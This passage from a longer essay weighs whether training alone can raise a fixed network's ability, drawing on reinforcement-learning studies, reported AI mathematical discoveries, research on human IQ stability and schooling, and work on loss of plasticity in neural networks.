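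Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. This held for mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The mathematical models were Qwen2.5, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion. The programming models had 7 and 14 billion, and the picture model had 7 billion. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. In one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score with 256 attempts fell.

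The base models also gave high probability to the trained models' solutions, although Yue and colleagues checked this on only two competition problems. They concluded that current methods make a model find its good solutions more often but lose some of its rare ones.

Another result in the same study supports the sceptics less. Developers had trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. This training, called distillation, raised the model's score however many attempts it was allowed. Better data extended the range of problems the same network could solve, so the base model's architecture had evidently not been holding it back. A sceptic can reply that the model had merely learned R1's methods.

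### Lucky guesses and longer training

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) objects that pass@k counts right answers reached through wrong reasoning. This could matter a great deal on AIME, an American mathematics competition where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. On such a question, 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. When the researchers also required correct reasoning, they found that reinforcement learning helped at every number of attempts.

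Yue and colleagues had tried to rule out lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems. On school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing also cannot easily explain the programming results, because the code had to pass every test. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but these checks cover too few problems to show how much of the pattern it explains.

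A second objection is that the training was too short. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would eventually let a model solve problems its base model can't. The ProRL project (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for far longer and reported that the range of problems it could solve grew. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) describes a related view, that the range narrows only in fields where the base model was already well trained and can expand substantially elsewhere. The paper itself concludes, however, that current methods mostly preserve the base model's range.

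### Finishing, reliability and reach

More recent work supports Yue and colleagues on a wider set of models. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, with the models their developers had started from. The starting models could already write long chains of thought, and all 20 had then practised competition mathematics. Yang gave each model eight attempts per problem in mathematics and physics, then split the change in its single-attempt score into three parts:

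- finishing, which means answering before the token limit runs out
- reliability, which means being right more often once it has finished
- reach, which means solving problems that the base model finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus the reverse cases

With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. On the problems where this advantage was clearest at the lower limit, the trained models scored 68% and the base models 44%. The base models scored 80% when given about 64,000 tokens, so they had needed more tokens rather than more ability.

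When the base models had enough room, most of the gain came from reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of the four problem sets. Yang rechecked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and the result held for only about five (3.5%).

Eight failures are weak evidence that a base model cannot solve a problem, so Yang's definition makes it easy to count something as new. The test still found little that was new, which is good evidence that reinforcement learning mostly brought out existing ability in these models. One of them was the second version of ProRL, whose entire gain on physics came from finishing within the limit. This weakens the argument from longer training, but it does not settle what happens in fields that the base model barely knows.

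The physics scores are also some evidence against premise 1. Where developers disclosed the training mixture, physics almost always made up at most about 1% of the problems. Yet all 16 models whose base had enough room to finish its answers became more reliable on physics, by about 3 points on average. Practice in other subjects therefore helped with physics, although physics problems involve a good deal of mathematics.

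### Why either answer is a problem for premise 3

Researchers have also looked for new ability inside the networks, with mixed results. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tracked patterns of internal activity linked to reasoning. Many existed before training and only grew stronger, but 13 went from almost no effect to a clear one. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had built these 13 from scratch. However, a pattern that is inactive at first may still be latent, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

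Reinforcement learning either creates new ability or brings out ability that the network had already gained from ordinary training on text, and neither requires a new architecture. *The Invisible Leash* considers it unlikely that the same method could unlock advanced reasoning in GPT-2. GPT-2 is also a transformer, so its limits probably have more to do with size and data than with the basic design. Sceptics can still say that the ability consists of memorised methods, which pass@k can neither confirm nor rule out.

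The distinction between reliability and new ability also becomes less useful on long problems, because errors compound, as they did with the cup swaps. On the same assumptions, a model that gets each of 200 steps right 90% of the time will complete the solution less than once in a billion attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it in about 13% of attempts. The first model was able to do each step, but in practice nobody could have run it enough times to see a complete solution.

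### An algorithm that experts had missed

In a problem called 3SUM, the task is to decide whether any three numbers on a list add up to zero. For −9, 2, 4, 5 and 8 the answer is yes, because −9 + 4 + 5 = 0. The textbook method takes time proportional to n² for n numbers. In the all-pairs shortest paths problem, the task is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network, and the textbook method takes time proportional to n³ for n points. Decades of work had improved on these methods only slightly, and many results in computer science depended on the assumption that lower exponents were impossible.

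*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both assumptions, with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. The result has no practical benefit yet, because the lower exponent alone would save only about 1% of the running time for 3SUM on a million numbers, and the method has enormous overhead. But computer scientists had never found an improvement of this kind before, and the new method also speeds up solving many related problems.

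Claude, an internal research model at Anthropic, discovered the central algorithm. An employee had asked it to check and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. Claude instead found a faster way to solve the problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session produced 16 million tokens with no human input.

The algorithm computes selected entries in a large table of products without computing the rest. It adapts a 1982 method by Don Coppersmith that repeatedly applies a small algebraic identity. The algorithm skips the branches that the selected entries don't need. People had developed these techniques and proved that the task is connected to 3SUM and shortest paths. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended the result. They had previously tried similar approaches with other identities without success.

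Other researchers soon found an easier route. Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) lowered the exponent for whole numbers to 1.965 in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, using techniques that specialists already knew. They report that some researchers thought people could have found the original breakthrough earlier with better luck. They also admit that they would not have seriously tried their own approach without that breakthrough.

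### The human part in the Riemann proof

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis involved much more human guidance, because Alpöge steered it. The work began in earnest on 6 October 2026, and the decisive combination of methods came on 15 November, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

Claude did much more than fill in details. For example, IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Claude suggested how long to make a chain of theta lifts (operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another). Alpöge also acknowledged that he had a limited command of some of the mathematics, so he is unlikely to have supplied every idea himself. The collaboration generated over 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Over six weeks, that is about 6,000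 pages a day.

The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. A small core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the basic rules of logic. Several versions of the kernel exist in different programming languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof and the wording of the statement it proves. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said no human understands the proof yet.

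### Whether the cleverness is only apparent

Neither result was in the training text, so Claude cannot have been repeating an answer it had read. The phrase "apparent cleverness" therefore doesn't fit if it means recalling other people's solutions. The 3SUM algorithm is partly a recombination of known techniques, but mathematicians also work that way, and two experts had tried something similar and failed.

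Speed alone doesn't explain these results well either, though it may explain some others. In July 2026, Alpöge used a Claude model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about polynomials. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg was unimpressed, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, because machines can easily check more polynomials than people can. A search can find a single counterexample, but searching through more cases could never prove that an algorithm is fast on every possible input, or that infinitely many points lie on a line.

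The published successes may still overstate how often models succeed. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) reports that, for its October release, OpenAI asked an internal model to try about 4,000 problems, and the model produced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Most came from a single prompt and took about three hours' worth of compute per solution on average. Humans therefore did little of the work, but the model failed on most of the problems. Anthropic has not disclosed how many similar sessions failed before or after the one that produced the 3SUM algorithm.

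These results also provide little evidence about efficient learning, which Chollet's definition requires. Claude's training on mathematics counts too, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much text Claude was trained on or how many checkable problems it had practised on. A system that needed thousands of times more practice than a mathematician could still have made the same discovery. The work on the problem itself took sixteen million tokens, or roughly 12 million words. A person talking for eight hours a day would need more than five months to say that much, which is not an excessive amount of thought for a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades.

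Marcus's doubt about fields such as medicine and business, where programs cannot check the work so easily, also remains.

As with GPT-6 Astra, the greater obstacle for premise 3 is that outsiders do not know whether the architecture changed. Alman and Vassilevska Williams identify the system only as an internal research model. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved another famous assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, and OpenAI has been no more open about those results. If either company made a major change to the design, its results may even support the sceptics. Russell Impagliazzo, who co-proposed the hypothesis, told AFP that a human who solves a problem also shares the thinking behind the solution, and that the closest substitute is access to the model itself, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

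## What stabilises in human intelligence after childhood

In the sceptics' analogy, adults go on learning for decades while their intelligence stays where it was at the end of childhood. Psychologists have tested some people twice, up to 79 years apart, and the results support only part of this claim.

Intelligence can be stable in two senses. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rank-order stability, which is how far people keep their position relative to one another, from mean-level change, which is how far the average rises or falls. If every runner in a club becomes a minute faster over a mile, their average time falls but their ranking stays the same.

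### Why a constant IQ can hide years of progress

An IQ test has no fixed unit like the centimetre. The tester counts the correct answers and compares this raw score with the scores of other people of the same age:

IQ = 100 + 15·(x − m)/s

Here x is the raw score, m is the average for the age group and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the group's scores spread. In practice, testers look up the result in a conversion table for each age.

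Suppose that on the 60-puzzle version of Raven's matrices, the average seven-year-old solves 18 puzzles and the average seventeen-year-old solves 44, with a standard deviation of 8 at both ages. A girl who solves 18 at seven and 44 at seventeen has an IQ of 100 both times because she improved at the usual rate. If she had stopped improving at seven, her IQ at seventeen would be 100 + 15·(18 − 44)/8, or about 51.

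Real raw scores show this growth. *Age-Related Changes and Reorganization of Creativity and Intelligence Indices* reports that university students solved more of the Raven's puzzles than schoolchildren in all five sets, and that the gap widened as the sets became harder. University students are a selected group, so age explains only part of the gap. *The corpus callosum as anatomical marker of intelligence?* reports that raw scores accounted for at most 42% of the variation in IQ in a developmental study of nearly 500 people, because the same number of right answers can be excellent at one age and poor at another.

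Nobody adjusts a language model's loss in this way. If developers graded each model only against others released in the same year, the average score would be 100 every year, despite all the progress since GPT-2. To compare people with models, we need to know what happens to people's raw scores as well as their ranks.

### How well people keep their rank

Breit and colleagues combined 205 studies that had tested a total of 87,408 people more than once. For people first tested at 20 and tested again five years later, the average correlation between the two scores was 0.76. At that correlation, people who score 115 the first time average about 111 the second time, and roughly a third of people end up more than 10 points from the score predicted from their first test. Some of this movement is measurement error. In the studies that reported how reliable their tests were, correcting for error raised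 the average correlation from 0.76 to about 0.86.

Young children's rankings change much more. Tucker-Drob and Briley (2014) combined studies of twins and adopted children and found that the correlation between scores six years apart rose from just above 0.2 in infancy to above 0.7 by the age of 12. In Breit and colleagues' larger collection, stability was low before school age, rose quickly during childhood, levelled off at around 20 and stayed high into old age.

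Gustavson, Borriello and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of general cognitive ability from infancy to adulthood*, followed 1,098 twins in Colorado from infancy to about age 30. The tests at seven and nine months included whether a baby preferred new toys to familiar ones. That preference correlated at only 0.16 with general ability in adulthood, and testers' ratings of how well a baby stayed on task correlated at 0.18. From age seven, the correlations between tests were much higher, from 0.72 to 0.86, according to Hedrih (2025), in *Cognitive ability becomes increasingly stable after age 3, study finds*.

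The low correlations in infancy do not prove that babies' abilities are unsettled. Tests of babies are less reliable, and looking at a new toy has little in common with solving a puzzle at 30. But even taken together, the infant tests predicted only about 13% of the variation in adult scores, according to CU Boulder's *What does a baby's babbling tell you about future intelligence?*

A stable ranking in adulthood can't show that experience has stopped having an effect, so it supports the sceptics less than it appears to. In Breit and colleagues' analysis, the adult correlation levelled off at about 0.78 for fluid reasoning and 0.85 for knowledge. Adults keep acquiring knowledge, yet they keep their rank in it at least as firmly as in reasoning. The stable ranking may only show that people who were ahead at 20 go on learning as fast as everyone else.

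### The Scottish children, seventy years later

In June 1932, schools across Scotland gave the same intelligence test to 87,498 children, almost every pupil born in 1921. In June 1947, they gave it to 70,805 children born in 1936. Decades later, researchers in Edinburgh traced some of these people and tested them again. *Cohort Profile Update* (Taylor, Pattie and Deary, 2018) reports that 550 people from the first survey joined the follow-up at about 79, and 1,091 from the second joined at about 70.

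Scores at age 11 had a correlation of 0.67 with scores at 70 and 0.54 with scores at 90, so they accounted for about 45% of the variation at 70 and 29% at 90. Correlations in other long studies are broadly similar. *Genes Determine Stability and the Environment Determines Change in Cognitive Ability* reports a correlation of 0.74 among 1,237 male twins who took the same military test 35 years apart. Deary and Brett (2015), in *Predicting and retrodicting intelligence between childhood and old age*, found a correlation of 0.72 between an individually administered test at 11 and a reading test at 77, although only 131 of the original 1,208 children took part in the follow-up.

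These correlations don't measure the level of ability, but the raw scores do. *Effect sizes of APOE e4 on the same general cognitive ability test* (Deary, Harris and colleagues, 2025) gives the raw scores for both groups. The younger group averaged 49.3 out of 76 at age 11 and 64.6 at 70, a rise of more than one standard deviation. Among the 457 people who took the test at 70, 76 and 79, the average fell from 66.7 to 64.5 and then 63.0. In the older group, the average for those who kept returning fell by almost one standard deviation between 79 and 90. Both groups still did better on every test in old age than they had at 11.

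The people who kept coming back were unrepresentative. In the younger group, they had averaged 51.6 at age 11, about two points more than the whole follow-up sample. The data also include no test between ages 11 and 70, so they cannot show when people reached their best or how much of the rise came after childhood. The test is mainly verbal reasoning, which draws on knowledge as well as fluid ability.

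At 11, the children born in 1936 scored 2.7 points higher than those born in 1921, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Fifteen years is far too short for the human brain to have evolved much, so the rise must have come from something in the children's lives, such as schooling, health or familiarity with tests. Psychologists call such rises between generations the Flynn effect. Grading each generation only against itself would have hidden the rise, because both would have averaged 100.

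### One curve falls while the other rises

Fluid abilities, which depend on effortful processing, include reasoning, working memory and speed. They rise quickly in childhood and begin to decline after young adulthood. Knowledge keeps increasing into late adulthood, according to Breit and colleagues, and declines only towards the end of life.

The exact ages depend on the test. *Association of Sedentary Behavior with Brain Structure and Intelligence in Children* describes a short intelligence test with one part for each ability. Raw scores on its matrix puzzles peak in late adolescence or early adulthood and then fall steadily, while vocabulary scores peak in middle adulthood. In *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span*, Lövdén, Fratiglioni and colleagues (2020) review studies that followed the same people over time, and report that fluid abilities start to decline in middle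 age or earlier and that the decline speeds up with age.

A test that mixes the two abilities can therefore give a nearly flat average even though both are changing. The fifty-year-old lawyer from the sceptics' analogy probably knows more words than she did at twenty-five but solves fewer matrix puzzles. Her IQ can stay the same because the tester compares her with other fifty-year-olds, who have changed in the same way.

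The falling curve is the best human evidence for the sceptics. Between 25 and 50, people gain an enormous amount of experience, yet their fluid ability declines on average. But their brains are also ageing, and the curve shows only the net effect. Experience might be raising fluid ability by less than ageing lowers it.

### Measuring what a school year does

The most useful studies of how experience affects intelligence look at schooling, because laws and birthdays sometimes give similar children different amounts of it. People with more education have higher IQs, but children with higher IQs also stay in education longer, so a simple comparison can't show how much schooling raises IQ. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 142 estimates, covering over 600,000 people, from three kinds of study that try to avoid this problem.

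One method compares people who had similar test scores before their education diverged. Each extra year of education was associated with a gain of 1.2 IQ points, usually measured decades later. But the extra years were not assigned at random, and the early test scores were imprecise. Suppose two eleven-year-olds both score 110, but one would usually score 115 and the other 105. The first is more likely to go to university and to score higher at 60, so a difference that already existed looks like an effect of university. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* makes this criticism of studies of higher education in particular, and questions whether they establish even a small effect.

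Changes in schooling laws provide better evidence. In the 1960s, Norway added two years to compulsory schooling, but the reform reached some municipalities earlier than others. Researchers could therefore compare young men of the same age, using tests they took on entering military service. They estimated a gain of 3.7 IQ points per year of schooling. Many pupils would have stayed in school anyway, so the calculation divides the average IQ gain by the average schooling the reform added. If a reform adds half a year on average and raises average IQ by 1 point, the estimate is 1/0.5, or 2 points per year.

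Across the studies of legal changes, the average gain was 2.1 points, with no sign that it was smaller in people tested at older ages. However, the estimates are imprecise and apply mainly to pupils who would have left school as early as they could. They are also valid only if the reforms affected intelligence solely through the extra schooling.

The remaining method uses the cut-off date for starting school. Children born a few days apart, on either side of that date, can be a whole school year apart. Researchers estimate how scores rise with age within each year group, extend both trends to the cut-off date and measure the jump between them. On average, a year of school added 5.2 IQ points. This is the largest of the three estimates but perhaps the least relevant to lasting intelligence. The children were about 10 years old, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that had followed them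 into adulthood. Many of the tests also covered subjects that schools teach directly, such as reading and arithmetic, and the gain on those was 6.2 points, compared with 3.8 on the others.

*How much does education improve intelligence?* estimates that each additional year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic variants linked to longer education as a kind of natural experiment and estimated a similar gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 points, per year. It also found that intelligence affects how long people stay in education.

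We cannot multiply these figures by ten to estimate the effect of ten years of school. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob knew of no rigorous study that had tested whether the gains from successive years add up, and they expected the benefit to shrink eventually. The gain also seems to be a one-off rise in ability. Lövdén and colleagues found that more educated people usually start from a higher point but decline in old age at about the same rate as others.

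### General ability or separate skills

Even if all of this is true, school may only improve skills that appear on intelligence tests. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested this idea with the 1,091 Scots born in 1936. Their data included everyone's years of schooling, a test score from age 11 for most of them, and scores on ten different tests from about age 70.

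If education raises the general factor, it should improve scores on every test in proportion to how strongly the test depends on that factor, which is called the test's loading. For example, if a year of school raises the general factor by 0.1 standard deviations, scores on three tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should rise by 0.08, 0.07 and 0.06 standard deviations. If education improves separate skills instead, the gains can follow any pattern.

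The researchers compared three statistical models. In the first, education affected test scores only through the general factor. In the second, it also affected some scores directly, and in the third, it had only direct effects. All three models fitted the data well, but the one with only direct effects fitted best. Education was directly linked to scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly on remembering a story, but not significantly to scores on the other three, which tested short-term or working memory.

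This supports the sceptics less than the contrast between "general ability" and "specific skills" suggests. One of the seven tests was matrix reasoning, a standard measure of fluid ability that requires no school knowledge. The preference for the last model also became marginal in a check in which the team adjusted each test separately for the score at 11. Nobody had assigned these people to longer or shorter schooling, so the analysis cannot fully separate the effects of schooling from those of family background or ambition.

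*Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) uses the cut-off date for starting school to estimate the effect of a year of school on 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11. After adjustment for age, family circumstances and genetic differences, a year of school raised knowledge by 0.22 standard deviations, and fluid intelligence and working memory by 0.14 each. It raised scores on the general factor of intelligence by a similar amount.

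The two studies conflict less directly than they seem to. A general-factor score rises if schooling improves scores on several of the tests, even for unrelated reasons. Unlike the Scottish researchers, Judd and colleagues did not test whether separate effects on each task would explain their data better. Their results show that schooling improves performance on fluid tasks at that age, which is more than premise 1 allows. The results do not show whether the improvement lasts, and the study measured working memory with a single task.

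Judd and colleagues also found no sign that schooling helped children from richer families, or those with favourable genetic scores, more or less than others. Differences too small for the study to detect could still add up over many years. But as far as the data show, an extra year of schooling raised the children's abilities without changing their ranking, and a rank correlation would miss that kind of gain.

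### A school year and the brain

If experience raises intelligence, it must change the brain. Judd and Kievit (2025), in *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure*, looked for such a change using another reform. On 1 September 1972, Britain raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16. Pupils born on or after 1 September 1957 had to stay for another year, while those born a day earlier could leave at 15.

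About 46 years later, many people from these age groups had brain scans for UK Biobank, a large health study. Judd and Kievit had scans of over 30,000 people born within ten years of the cut-off date, and a typical analysis used about 5,000 born close to it. They found no jump at the cut-off in the brain's total volume, the thickness or area of its outer layer, or the condition of its connecting fibres, and none in the dozens of separate regions they checked.

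The study's main weakness is that the law affected few of its participants. UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier and better educated than average, and Judd and Kievit estimate that only about 10% of them stayed at school because of the reform. If the extra year thickened the cortex of those people by 0.2 standard deviations, the average for everyone born after the cut-off would rise by only 0.02. Comparing two groups of 2,500 people has a statistical uncertainty of about 0.03 standard deviations, so an effect this small could easily go unnoticed. The result is good evidence against a large, lasting change but weak evidence against a modest one.

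The long delay also leaves several explanations open. Experiments with juggling and memory training have found visible brain changes soon after practice. Judd and Kievit suggest that the brain may expand while a person learns and then return to its earlier size, leaving changes too fine for an ordinary scanner to detect. The effect may also have faded over 46 years.

This kind of scanner can measure the size and shape of brain regions but not the strength of individual connections, which are the brain's closest equivalent to a neural network's parameters. So even if schooling had no effect on what a scanner can measure, experience could still change intelligence. Training a neural network also leaves its size and layout unchanged. If other studies are right that this reform improved cognitive ability, finding better scores without a visible change in brain structure fits the view that a fixed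 design can become more capable through experience.

Judd and Kievit also show that simply comparing people with more and less education can mislead. Among people born within a few months of the cut-off, those with more education had a larger cortical surface. But the reform had no detectable effect on surface area, so the link probably comes mostly from differences in genes and upbringing that influence both education and the brain.

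### Similar brains, very different abilities

Differences between people are another problem for the comparison with networks. One healthy adult's brain is rarely twice the volume of another's, yet some people make discoveries in mathematics while others struggle with fractions. People with larger brains have higher IQs on average, but the correlation is modest.

The scaling laws for language models suggest much smaller differences. With an exponent of about 0.35, as in the later fits of the Chinchilla formula, 20% more parameters reduce the loss caused by limited model size by only about 6%, and twice as many reduce it by about 21%. If brains followed a similar law, differences in brain size could not explain much of the range in human ability.

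The range of human intelligence may be smaller than IQ scores suggest. The scores rank people but do not measure amounts of intelligence, so a person with an IQ of 130 is not 30% more intelligent than one with 100. Test designers also leave out tasks that nearly everyone can do, such as recognising a face or following a conversation, although these are very hard for many animals and were long hard for computers. On a scale that included such tasks, most people might be close together.

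Small differences in reliability can also produce large differences in results, because errors compound in people's reasoning as they do in a model's. Two people who are almost equally reliable at each step of a long argument could still perform very differently on hard problems.

A third possibility is that brains of equal size differ in the density of their neurons, the pattern of their connections, the amount of random noise in their signals or how readily the connections change with experience. Many small genetic differences could affect each of these. In an artificial neural network, some of these properties would correspond to architecture, but others would be closer to the settings of the learning algorithm.

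Nobody knows how much each explanation contributes, so the human case is a poor guide to premise 3. All healthy people share the same general brain plan but differ widely in fluid ability, so the plan does not determine how much of that ability a person has. If the fine pattern of connections also counts as architecture, then learning itself is a change of architecture, because experience changes that pattern too.

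### Growing and learning at the same time

People's rank in intelligence relative to others their age stabilises from about late adolescence. Their abilities improve throughout childhood and keep changing afterwards, in ways that differ by ability. These patterns don't show what caused the improvement in childhood. To separate the effects of brain development from those of experience, researchers would have to let one change while holding the other constant, and no ethical experiment could do that for a whole childhood.

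Genetic studies don't settle whether this stability comes from structure or experience. Tucker-Drob and Briley found that the increase in rank-order stability during childhood was almost entirely genetic, but genes also influence which experiences children have. A child who enjoys books reads more, and adults may give that child more to read. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, followed 10,000 British children, using a score that adds up many genetic variants associated with adult ability. The score predicted almost none of the variation in ability in infancy but 12% by early adulthood, and children with higher scores improved faster. The variants might build a better brain, help children learn more from the same experience or lead them to seek out more of it.

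Gustavson and colleagues attributed 10% of the variation in adult ability to environments that twins shared by the age of one or two, and 22% to genetic influences already present by the age of three.

The cut-off date for starting school comes closest to the missing experiment, because it keeps age almost constant while changing the amount of schooling. Judd and colleagues' results can be converted to IQ points:

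| Ability | Gain from a year of school | Gain from a year of age | School's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3.3 | 3.0 | 52% |
| Fluid intelligence | 2.1 | 3.9 | 35% |
| Working memory | 2.1 | 1.0 | 69% |

At about ten years old, then, roughly a third of a year's improvement in fluid intelligence came from school. That proportion is uncertain, because in an earlier study of over 12,000 Israeli children, which Ritchie and Tucker-Drob describe, school had about twice the effect of age, so its share would be two-thirds. The rest includes the effects of another year of conversation, games and books outside school, as well as brain growth. Brain growth may also determine how much a child can gain from a lesson, in which case adding up separate shares is too simple.

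Fluid ability peaks in late adolescence or early adulthood, but it is unclear why. The brain is finishing its development at about that age, but most people are also leaving full-time education, and many then spend the next forty years practising one occupation. Their ability could stop rising because the brain has matured, because they meet a narrower range of new problems, or both.

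## Whether a network's ability to learn also declines with training

Researchers can separate the effects of experience from those of maturation in a neural network, which they cannot do in a child. The network's architecture does not mature or age, so any change in how well it learns must come from training. If networks also learn less easily as training goes on, experience alone can produce a decline similar to the one seen in humans.

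### A different childhood or a longer adulthood

The sceptics' analogy treats extra training data as extra years of adult life, which fits the case where a developer trains a finished model further. In most scaling experiments, though, developers start a new model from random parameters and train it on more text. That model is closer to a person who had a richer childhood, and a fifty-year-old's stable IQ doesn't show how a richer childhood would have affected it.

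A network trained in stages can end up less accurate than one trained on all the same data from the start. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an 18-layer image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and then on the whole collection. It classified 74.4% of new images correctly, while a network of the same design trained on the whole collection from the start classified 78.0% correctly. Both had learned their training images perfectly. With 100 categories, the scores were 35.0% for training in stages and 41.4% for training on everything from the start. On pictures of house numbers, there was almost no difference.

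A single long training run also looks a little like human development, because scores rise quickly and then level off. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports tests of 54 copies of one language model, saved at different points in its training. By 2.5 trillion tokens, the model had made 92% of its total improvement on the MMLU exam, and the last 1.7 trillion tokens added under three points. The scaling laws predict this levelling off anyway, so it does not show that the model has become worse at learning. To detect a decline, researchers have to give the network something new and measure how well it learns it.

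### Blurred images, early and late

A child born with a cataract may never see well through that eye if surgery comes too late. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar "critical period" in image classifiers. They shrank the CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged them again, which destroyed the fine detail. They trained a network on these blurred images for a while, then on clear ones for 160 passes through the collection. A comparison network trained only on the clear images, also for 160 passes.

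If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and its final error rate was up to three times as high. The researchers then blurred the images for only 40 passes, starting at different points. The damage was greatest when the blur began after about 30 passes, while the network was still improving quickly. The same blur had little or no effect when it began much later.

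Some early disturbances did no lasting harm. Networks first trained on upside-down images soon recovered. Pure random noise did less damage than blur, perhaps because a network trained on blurred images learns that fine detail does not exist, while one trained on noise learns almost nothing about images.

To explain this, Achille and colleagues measured how strongly each layer's parameters affected the output. In normal training, the total effect rose quickly and then fell as performance levelled off. When trained on blurred images, the network came to rely mostly on its top layer. If training switched to clear images early enough, the network shifted back towards the middle layers, which handle finer detail. After the early phase, the balance between layers hardly changed.

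These results partly support the sceptics, because they show that more good data cannot always repair a bad start. But they count against the strict reading of premise 3, because networks with the same architecture and the same amount of clear data ended up with very different abilities. Architecture still had an effect, since the damage was greater in deeper networks.

### Thousands of tasks in a row

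Adult learning is closer to a long series of new tasks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) created such a series from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They paired its 1,000 categories, so that a network might first learn to tell cats from houses and then to tell stop signs from school buses. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images, and the tasks did not get harder.

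The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear network, and some did worse. Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity. It is different from forgetting because the networks had become bad at learning the new task, regardless of how much they remembered of the old ones.

Dohare and colleagues found three changes inside such networks:

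- Many units (the small elements that combine several inputs into one number) became almost permanently inactive.
- The parameters kept growing, which can make each training step matter less.
- The remaining units became more alike, so the network had less variety to build on.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps a running score for each unit, based on the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing connections. From time to time, the algorithm gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming connections and sets its outgoing connections to zero, so the new unit does not disturb what the network already does. It then protects the new unit from replacement until it has had time to become useful. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced only about one unit every 200 steps in a layer of 512. With this method, networks kept their ability to learn for as long as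 the researchers tested them.

Penalising large parameters also helped, as did a method from Ash and Adams that shrinks every parameter and adds a little noise. All three remedies change the training method without changing the architecture. Changing the architecture may also help. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) explores networks whose units behave more like those of a linear network, which does not lose plasticity. But a different training method was enough in Dohare and colleagues' experiments, so the architecture cannot have made the decline inevitable.

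### Longer pretraining, worse results after tuning

After pretraining, developers usually "fine-tune" a language model by training it further on a smaller, more specialised dataset, such as examples of helpful answers. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether longer pretraining always helps with fine-tuning. It used saved copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters.

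Before fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on the same conversations, it was worse, by up to 3% at following instructions and about 2% on general tests. It performed only as well as a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers called this "catastrophic overtraining".

The researchers traced this decline to models' growing sensitivity to changes in their parameters. When they added the same amount of random noise to the parameters of small models, those with longer pretraining lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning also caused greater losses in models with longer pretraining. Longer pretraining therefore gives a model more ability but makes that ability easier to damage, and past some point the extra damage outweighs the extra ability.

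Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute much of this growing sensitivity to the lowering of the learning rate during pretraining. In two models whose developers had held the rate constant for most of the run, sensitivity stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose sharply. In one of them, SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. So the number of tokens is probably not the whole cause. It may still matter, because Springer and colleagues found that sensitivity grew with longer training even among small models whose learning rate had always fallen to zero by the end. But their longer runs also spent more steps at low rates, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

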